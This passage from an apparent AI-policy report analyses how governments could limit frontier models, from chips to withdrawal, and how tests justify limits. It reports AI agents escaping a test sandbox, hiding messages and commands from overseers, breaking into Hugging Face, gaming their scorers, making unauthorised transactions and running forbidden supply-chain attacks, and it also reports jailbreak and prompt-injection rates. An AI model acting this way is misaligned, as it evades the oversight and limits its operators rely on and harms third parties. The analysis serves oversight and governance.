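The government could answer that access to a model gives away its technology through distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first model's replies to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the version of an ordinary program that computers run as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

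Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. He suggested that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for instance if they contain information necessary for building attack software. That argument might justify blocking particular answers, but the order restricted the models as a whole. Mayer Brown notes that the order didn't identify any controlled items for which the models were necessary.

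No court has decided the matter. Legion, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential" (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

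The R Street Institute, another think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as inventories that inspectors can track by serial number. This objection seems stronger for open-weight models than for Fable, which Anthropic shut off within hours. A greater practical weakness is that export controls restrict only who receives a technology. They would have been of no obvious use against the July break-in at Hugging Face, where the danger came from what OpenAI's agents did during a test.

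### Deciding without published criteria

The department had not published a test for imposing or lifting restrictions on a model. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) published. They asked what technical evaluations the order was based on, whether other public models had the same capability, what criteria had to be met for the restriction to end, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the export-control statute. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

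The government stated no test for lifting the order, so the conditions varied with the speaker. An official told Axios on the first day that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Sacks said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak. When Lutnick partly reopened access, he cited safeguards against the models being diverted to the wrong users, and the final settlement included cooperation on future models. Each condition is defensible, but a company that met one could not have known whether that was enough.

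Outsiders had no way to check whether the department was treating companies alike. If GPT-5.5 could do what Amazon's report described, a consistent rule might have applied to OpenAI as well, unless the deciding factor was Mythos's greater underlying ability. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. It was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in March, and this added to suspicion that the order was a punishment. Published criteria would have given critics and courts a standard to compare the decision with, though they would not have ruled out a bad motive.

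Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score jailbreaks on four criteria: how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scheme. It would give officials a shared vocabulary, although a government would probably want its own testers to assign the scores.

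The Atlantic Council wants the department to publish which capabilities trigger a review, what level of severity justifies a restriction, how long the notice period is and how to appeal. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information with government testers if a disclosure can lead to enforcement. The Amazon case partly supports that concern, since one company's model went offline after a security report about it.

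The lack of procedure also made the order easier to undo. Lutnick could reopen access for selected users after two weeks and for everyone else four days later, much faster than an agency can usually change a rule. Anthropic was in an unusually good position to negotiate, with a valuation above $900 billion and technical staff who met officials within three days. A small developer might have waited much longer. It is also impossible to tell from this case whether the shutdown prevented an attack, or whether Anthropic would have improved the classifier as quickly without it.

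### The measures since June

The framework for the voluntary reviews was due on 1 August. The executive order told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to design it in consultation with the government's standards institute. Companies can legally decline to take part, but HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the reviews can be when the government has shown that it may impose export controls after a model is released.

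On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. A president can create such a body and use it to direct federal staff, but it would need statutory authority to give a developer binding orders.

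The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has statutory powers to compel companies to produce documents and to take them to court for deceiving or unfairly harming consumers. On 30 September, an official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). An inquiry does not itself restrict a model, and a court case would have to rest on a breach of those general laws.

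The Pentagon's restriction on Anthropic has legal force, but it covers only what the military and its suppliers may use. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals court allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude models from its supply chain, and that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. The Commerce Department's June letter remains the closest thing to a federal operating limit on a model already in public use. The department could send another, and Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would give such a power a basis in statute. Anthropic, which has drafted its own bill, said in its statement of 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

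## Where in an AI system's life could a limit apply?

A government could apply a limit at eight points, from the chips that train a model to the withdrawal of the finished system. Limits on chips and training take effect before anyone knows exactly what a model can do. Limits on a running service can be much more precise, but they don't cover models that a company uses only internally or copies that other people already hold.

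### Chips and data centres

Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, so officials can count the chips and inspect the sites. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American lawmakers from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers operating above 10^17 operations per second (FLOP/s). Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Developers would need a separate training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations (FLOP) to train.

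The compute threshold is a speed and the training threshold is a total, so dividing the total by the speed gives a time:

10^25 operations ÷ 10^17 operations per second = 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years

A site exactly at the compute threshold would therefore need about three years at full use, or about eight years at a more realistic 40% use, to train a model that just reaches the training threshold. The compute licence would cover sites far too small to train such a model alone, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by splitting up a training run. A developer could still do so by using twelve sites just under the threshold, which could finish the run in about 96 days at full use if they were connected well enough to work as one.

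Because the threshold is low, universities and companies that never train a frontier model could need a licence. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at a precision common in training, so about 100 of them would put a site over the threshold. Chips run faster at lower numerical precision, and the brief doesn't specify which precision to use, so a regulator would have to set one before anyone could tell which sites the law covers.

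Hardware limits act slowly. Refusing a licence for a new data centre may delay a model that a developer plans to train there in a year or two, but it has no effect on a model that already exists. An official can reverse the refusal later, though the data centre's owner can't recover the lost time. Officials also can't tell from a count of chips whether they are being used to train an AI model or forecast the weather.

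### Cloud providers

A cloud provider knows who pays for its computing power, how many chips they use and for how long. The customer checks ControlAI proposes would use that knowledge to find developers who train large models without a licence. Providers don't usually look at what a customer runs, so they would have to infer a training run from the pattern of use, such as thousands of chips working together for weeks.

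A government depends least on the developer when it applies a limit through the computing provider, which can cut off a customer within minutes without the customer's cooperation. The measure is crude because the same account may support both a risky training run and a service that thousands of businesses use. It is easy to undo, since the provider can restore the account and the developer can usually resume training from its last saved version.

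Cloud limits don't cover developers that own their data centres. They can also miss a customer that divides its work among several providers or rents through other companies. To catch that customer, providers would have to share data about their clients with each other or with the government, which would reduce those clients' privacy.

### The training run

ControlAI's training licence would require applicants to submit a detailed plan for managing risks, including procedures for shutting a system down. The regulator would have to judge the plan because there is no model to test before the training run starts. During the run, a developer can count the operations used so far and test checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of the model.

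Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that training compute identifies the right models to regulate. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which performs better the longer it works on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at maths and coding. It would almost certainly have fallen outside the California bill that Newsom vetoed that year, which set its threshold at 10^26 training operations.

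It is also hard to define what counts toward a compute threshold. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a checkpoint, and the law would have to say whether those operations count. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid this problem, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would give developers a reason not to investigate their models, because a company that doesn't look for dangerous abilities will have none to report. A regulator could weaken that incentive by requiring the same tests of every large developer.

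The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to measure how a model behaves during training as well. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible tried more and more often to search for hidden files and probe network settings during one of its training runs. Some attempts earned a reward, which may have taught the model to make more of them. OpenAI discovered the trend only after the incident. A licence could require a developer to track how often a model makes such attempts during training and to pause when the rate passes a set level.

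Pausing training is quick and reversible. After the incident, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It held back its largest run until 28 August, by which time it had new security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company called the cost and the delay to its research significant. No law required this pause, so OpenAI also decided when the conditions for ending it had been met.

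### Internal deployment and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on several models. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had prepared for customers, also took part.

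OpenAI had several chances to notice its agents' misbehaviour before the break-in at Hugging Face. In May, during training, agents began leaving notes for each other in a shared service meant only for installing software. By late May an internal team had seen both the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. The service failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents found new weaknesses within a day or so. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had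 missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

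METR's account is the best outside evidence, but OpenAI set its scope. Three investigators spent six days at the company and focused on one week in July. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR indicated where the important cuts were. METR did not check OpenAI's account of what went wrong inside the company.

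Many kinds of limit would have made no difference. The main model had no scheduled release and no customers, so rules for delaying releases or vetting customers would not have applied. A rule requiring the model to refuse to write attack code would have defeated the purpose of the test, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full ability. ControlAI's training licence would have applied if the model took more than 10^25 operations to train, but OpenAI has said only that it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. ControlAI would also ban AI systems from escaping their designated environments, which would have made the escape illegal but would not have prevented it.

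A rule about the test environment would have been more relevant, although a simple duty to isolate the model might have achieved little. OpenAI had tested the isolation and believed it worked, but the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about. An inspector checking for isolation in June might well have approved the environment. OpenAI has since added separate layers of network control, so a single flaw should no longer let an agent out.

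Monitoring might have helped more. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight.

A rule about when to stop a test would probably have been the most useful limit. If the law had required OpenAI to halt any test in which agents used a forbidden network connection, OpenAI could have stopped this test after the alert of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity that triggered a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A regulator could make a similar rule binding and check the company's records of each alert.

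Under such a rule, a regulator would need records that agents can't alter, because about 7% of the agent transcripts that METR evaluated contained places where an agent had successfully disguised a command it ran. An order to stop might also have taken time to carry out, since OpenAI was still developing tools in August to find and halt tests across the whole company. But stopping a test does little harm to anyone outside the company. By OpenAI's account, neither the incident nor the response to it affected the availability of its products, so officials could reasonably be quick to order a pause at this stage.

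### Release

By release, testers can examine the finished model together with its safeguards. A limit at this point takes effect at once because the developer only has to delay the release. It also causes less disruption than a later limit because no customer depends on the model yet.

Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, went through a voluntary version of this process. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls OpenAI was applying, including isolated testing, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger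 encryption of the model's weights. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating and said it would release Astra with its most advanced cyber functions restricted.

ControlAI would also require companies that build products with a licensed model to get an application licence. They would have to declare each product's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled a licensed one and did not make the model significantly more capable. These licences would help officials find a harmless-looking model that someone has connected to dangerous tools, but they would require paperwork from a very large number of businesses.

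A release limit doesn't cover anything a company does with the model before release, and it can't account for uses or jailbreaks that nobody has thought to test. An official can reverse a decision to delay release, and can also reverse a decision to allow it if the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

### Hosted access

A developer that hosts a model can give different users different functions, because every request passes through its servers. OpenAI's Astra refuses a broad range of cybersecurity requests from ordinary users and an even broader range from accounts that the company considers risky. Security professionals can apply to a programme called Daybreak. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI split the programme into two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is for authorised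 attacks on a client's systems to find their weaknesses.

The tiers make a large practical difference. On 5 November OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes it as built to find and exploit security flaws. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

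OpenAI designed these tiers and decides who qualifies for them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would give that task to a public body such as a national AI safety institute. The lowest tier would offer deliberately limited models that anyone could use anonymously for learning. The middle tier would be for research and business, with identity checks that become stricter as models become more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and the operator would record their use. The public body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest of these four ratings would decide the tier.

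A developer can change access settings on its servers within hours and reverse the change just as fast. The weak points are the checks on users and the model's refusals. A criminal may steal a vetted customer's account, and a vetted employee may misuse one. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only other safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, could stop the remaining 8.5%.

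Access limits also affect the people who protect computer systems. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage to attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A regulator that sets access tiers would therefore need a fast way to approve legitimate defenders, including small ones with no connections at the developer.

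### The tools and permissions of agents

An AI agent can only do harm through something it can reach, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment system. The developer, or the business that connects the agent to its own systems, can record all of the agent's actions and require a person to approve some of them. Toh and Jain suggest a scale that a law could use. At level 0 a system only answers prompts. At level 2 it carries out plans with several steps while people check its progress. At level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed.

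Permissions can change immediately, for one agent or all of them, and the change is easy to reverse. Officials can also measure how well an agent keeps to its permissions. In OpenAI's tests, ETV Bharat reported, GPT-6 Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope 99.93% of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49% for its predecessor. Those are failure rates of 0.07% and 5.51%. If the hypothetical AI Safety Office in the first section accepted those tests, its 1% rule would restrict the old model's network access but not the new one's.

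The July incident exposed the main weakness of permission limits: they cover only the routes people have thought of. The agents were allowed to install software, and they used the installation service as a way out. Permission limits therefore work better when combined with monitoring that can interrupt an agent. OpenAI has built such a monitor into Astra. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if it intervenes in a task running inside another company's software, the task stops.

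### Slowing, restricting or suspending a running service

An official who finds a danger in a service that people already use has several options short of shutting it down. The mildest is to slow the service by capping the number of requests per user or the number of agents that may run at once. This limits the total damage and gives staff time to investigate, but it doesn't prevent a disaster that takes only one action. It would suit large-scale automated fraud better than a request for help with a biological weapon.

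Disabling one function, such as web browsing or running code, is more precise if investigators know which function is responsible, but it can fail when the danger arises from several functions together. If the danger comes from certain people, the developer can restrict the service to vetted users. That can fail when users' identities are uncertain, as Anthropic found when it could not tell which of its customers were foreign.

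Returning to an earlier version works well when an update has caused the problem, if the developer has kept the old version ready to run. But the older version may be less safe even if it is less capable. OpenAI ran tests without the usual safeguards to see whether its models would attack the surrounding computer systems when given very hard or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while the newer Astra never did. An official who ordered OpenAI to replace Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol would be choosing a model with weaker hacking skills that is more likely to misuse them. The older model's safeguards would need to be checked before the switch.

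Suspension stops the whole service. It is the surest way to stop harm done through the developer's own servers and requires the least knowledge of the cause, but it also harms the most customers.

A product that a business has built on a model may stop working. If an agent halts midway, it may leave a payment half-processed or a database partly changed. Even careful monitoring causes some disruption, and OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, particularly long tasks. Customers can move to another model, but they may first have to rewrite their instructions and repeat their own tests, and a rival may not have enough computing power for everyone who switches on the same day. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June, it kept its older models running, so its customers could fall back on those.

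Regulators could require developers to prepare for an order to shut down a system. A developer could keep a tested older model available, let tasks in progress reach a safe stopping point while refusing new ones, and maintain a list of customers, such as hospitals, that need extra time. Each of these precautions keeps some part of the system running longer. A grace period makes sense if the danger is a gradual rise in fraud, but it makes little sense if an agent is breaking into a power company. The order should therefore specify how long the developer has, and officials should work out these choices with developers before an emergency.

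### Withdrawal and open-weight models

Withdrawal ends a system's use permanently or until someone approves it again. A developer that holds all the copies can stop serving a model within hours. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of its internal research model, which prevented further use without destroying them. The international version of ControlAI's brief would let regulators delete the AI systems of developers who break its prohibitions. Deletion can't be undone, and it could destroy evidence that investigators need. Unless theft is the main concern, quarantine seems the better first step.

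A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option and the other controls that Toh and Jain list for hosted models, such as limiting requests and blocking users. A government could order websites to remove the files, but people who had already downloaded them could still run and share the model.

Testing an open-weight model before release also provides less assurance, because other people can change it afterwards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B using less than $200 of computing. A regulator testing such a model would have to assume that someone will remove its safeguards. Open weights have benefits, including private use, independent research and less dependence on a few companies, and for less capable models these may well outweigh the loss of control. For a frontier model, a limit can work reliably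 only if it applies before the weights are published.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If that lag held for cybersecurity, an open-weight model as capable as Astra was on 1 September 2026 would appear around the beginning of January 2027, but the lag in a particular skill could be longer or shorter. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon match the abilities behind the July incident.

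A limit that covers only closed models therefore gives defenders time. A few months can be valuable in cybersecurity. By 5 November, OpenAI had reported 304 critical flaws, with proposed fixes, in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. Attackers who later get a similar model can't use the flaws that people have already fixed. The same delay would be worth less against biological weapons, because people can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities in four months.

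A limit that applied only to closed developers could also shorten the lag between closed and open models. If closed developers had to delay their next models by two months while open developers carried on, the gap would shrink from four months to two. The effect would be smaller if open developers rely on distillation from closed models, because they would have to wait too. A government that wants a lasting limit on a capability would have to include open-weight developers, and it would need other governments' help to reach those abroad.

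### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, with less emphasis on which of their models cross a threshold. For example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. The trigger could instead be spending on computing power, or both kinds of spending. Officials can track a company's spending more easily than a model's technical properties, and the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models.

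The paper's stronger argument is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company may fail to protect a secret training method from spies, or it may run hundreds of small models that are more dangerous together. The Hugging Face incident, a year after the paper came out, fits this argument well. The danger came from many agents working together, a shared service with hidden flaws and staff who did not recognise the warnings. A law that covered OpenAI as a company could have imposed rules on all its testing, whether or not it planned to release the model.

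A spending threshold would miss some dangerous work. A small company could take a powerful open-weight model, remove its safeguards and train it further for hacking for far less than $1 billion. Spending is also a poor measure of how dangerous a company's work is, so large developers would have the same duties whether they were careful or reckless. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for other rules alongside theirs. A law could combine the two approaches by covering every company above a spending threshold and any smaller one whose model shows a specified dangerous ability.

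If the rules bind companies, a regulator must still decide at what stage of a system's life to apply each limit. For a large developer, rules on internal testing and agents' permissions look like the most useful starting point, because they can take effect quickly, do limited harm to customers and are easy to loosen. Limits on release would matter most for open-weight models, and limits on computing power would serve mainly as a backstop against developers who avoid the other rules.

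| Intervention point | What officials can measure | Who must act | How fast it works | What it misses | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Number, speed and location of chips | Owner of the site | Months to years | Existing models; what the chips are doing | Yes, but the lost time is gone |
| Cloud providers | Customers' identity and use of chips | Cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Developers with their own data centres; split orders | Yes |
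| Training run | Operations used; tests and behaviour of checkpoints | Developer | Hours | Gains from longer thinking time or new tools | Yes, from a saved version |
| Internal deployment | Alerts, network use and agents' actions | Developer | Minutes to hours, if it has the tools to stop a run | Unknown flaws; altered or missing records | Yes |
| Release | Capabilities and safeguards of the finished model | Developer | At once | Earlier internal use; untested uses | Yes for hosted models; no for published weights |
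| Hosted access | Users' identity and requests | Developer | Hours | Stolen accounts; jailbreaks; copies held elsewhere | Yes |
| Agents' tools and permissions | Each action and how often agents stray | Developer and business customer | At once | Routes nobody has thought of | Yes, but not the harm already done |
| Withdrawal | Whether the service has stopped and who holds copies | Developer or host | Hours for a hosted model | Stolen and published copies | Yes after quarantine; no after deletion |

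## What testing would justify a limit?

A test can justify a limit only if it answers the question the limit depends on. There are four such questions: what a model can do, what it tends to do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether the proposed limit would reduce the harm. The answer to one is often poor evidence about another. For example, a model that never tries to break into a bank may be more capable of it than one that tries often and fails.

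| Question | Typical test | Limits the answer can support |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Set it hard tasks with its safeguards off and plenty of time | Delayed release, vetted access, stronger protection of the weights |
| What does it tend to do? | Give it an ordinary task and a chance to exceed its instructions | Fewer tools, less autonomy, monitoring, human approval |
| Do its safeguards hold? | Have experts try to get round them | Release only with better safeguards, or only to vetted users |
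| Does the limit reduce harm? | Compare results with and without the limit | Imposing, keeping or dropping that limit |

### From a finding to a limit

OpenAI based its "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra on capability tests. In one, Astra built an attack that broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that it had to guard against both criminals using the model and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Officials can't tell from a capability test which of those dangers is greater, so such a test best supports limits that help with both, such as restricted access.

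Justifying a limit on autonomy requires evidence of how an AI system behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where the model always had a safe way to finish the task. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38%. A regulator could cite that result to require human approval before an agent spends money, even though making a payment takes no dangerous skill.

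OpenAI then repeated the tests after giving each model a policy on when to stop and ask the user. GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions fell from 38% to 7.4%, and its overall rate of harmful outcomes fell by 57%, from 18.8% to 8%. Astra's overall rate fell by only 12%, from 3.4% to 3%. A rule requiring such a policy would have reduced harmful outcomes much more with the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than with Astra.

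A safeguard can work as designed and still prevent little harm. An October 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools may achieve little, even if nobody bypasses the access checks.

### How much a clean record proves

The first section's example used a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate after *n* clean runs. If a model strays with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

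(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30,000 support a claim that it is below 0.01%. Showing that the failure rate is below a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many clean runs.

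The formula is valid only if the developer reports every run. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If its developer runs 20 such batches and reports only the best one, the chance that at least one batch has no failures is about 63%. A regulator should therefore require developers to register tests before running them.

The assumption that attempts are independent fails against determined attackers. A tester who runs 300 known jailbreaks learns how often those jailbreaks work. An attacker drops the methods that fail, improves the ones that nearly work, and reuses and shares any that succeed. A safeguard that stopped 299 of the 300 in testing could therefore fail almost every time once attackers find the one that works.

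When CAISI, the US government's model-testing body, tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, its experts found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. Testing each flaw separately might not have revealed a usable attack.

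Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, even if the attacker learns nothing from them. Gray Swan, a security company, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages or files could redirect Astra towards harmful actions. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and all the scenarios equally hard, Astra's figure would imply a chance of about 0.6% per attempt, and a 45% chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed. The actual chance over 100 attempts could be lower, because attacks may never work in some scenarios, or higher, because a skilled attacker would improve between attempts.

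The effort needed to break safeguards against misuse is a more useful measure than their failure rate. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested. A rule could require safeguards to withstand expert attack for a set number of hours, but that number would need regular review, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

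### Small samples

AISI tests hacking ability on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack on a company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10.

The success rate appears to have doubled, from 3 out of 10 to 6 out of 10, but ten attempts per version are too few to establish that. The exact 95% intervals, about 7% to 65% for the first rate and 26% to 88% for the second, overlap widely. If the two versions were equally able, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI had some further evidence of improvement, since the later version also completed an industrial control range that no earlier model had solved.

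Three successes show that the early version could carry out the attack, so an official deciding whether to restrict access wouldn't need to know which version was better. Even if the early version's true success rate were only 7%, an attacker who could try 40 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A small sample is enough here because the result is so lopsided. Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range above about 74%, at the same level of confidence as before.

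The range was easier than AISI intended because a configuration error gave the models access to internal systems from the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company: no security staff watching the network, one of Windows' main protections switched off, and no cloud services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI said its results show the models' minimum abilities, and it had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

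Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covered a skill missing from AISI's test, evading detection, and found almost no progress. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 52%, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Together, the two evaluations make a good case for restricting who may use Astra's cyber functions, but they give much weaker support for a claim that it could defeat a well-defended organisation.

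### How scoring changes the answer

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's standard method, which counts cheating as failure, gave about 11 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

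A law with a 40-hour threshold would have covered the model under two of these scoring methods but not under METR's standard one. The right method depends on what officials want to measure. If they want to know how well a model does honest software work, cheating should count as failure. If they are worried about hacking, a model that can break into the test to steal the answers has shown some of the ability they are looking for.

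Cheating by models is common enough that every evaluator needs a rule for handling it. AISI found that every model it tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

The time and computing power that testers allow also affect the result. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours, so a 24-hour test limit would have made at least half of those runs fail. A regulator therefore can't use a one-day test to rule out what an attacker could do in a week.

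The choice of scenario can reverse the ranking of two models. After the Hugging Face incident, AISI built simulated security exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, to test whether models would launch a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that the target will install. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had switched off the classifiers that should block such attacks, so these rates don't apply to the public product.

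In OpenAI's test with impossible or very hard tasks, described in the previous section, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the surrounding systems more than half the time and Astra never did. An official would restrict GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, based on this test alone, but would restrict Astra based on AISI's alone. Skill may explain part of the difference, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks and a weaker model may try and fail. OpenAI's test also used only two planted targets, and the company warns that zero attacks there do not show that Astra would respect every boundary.

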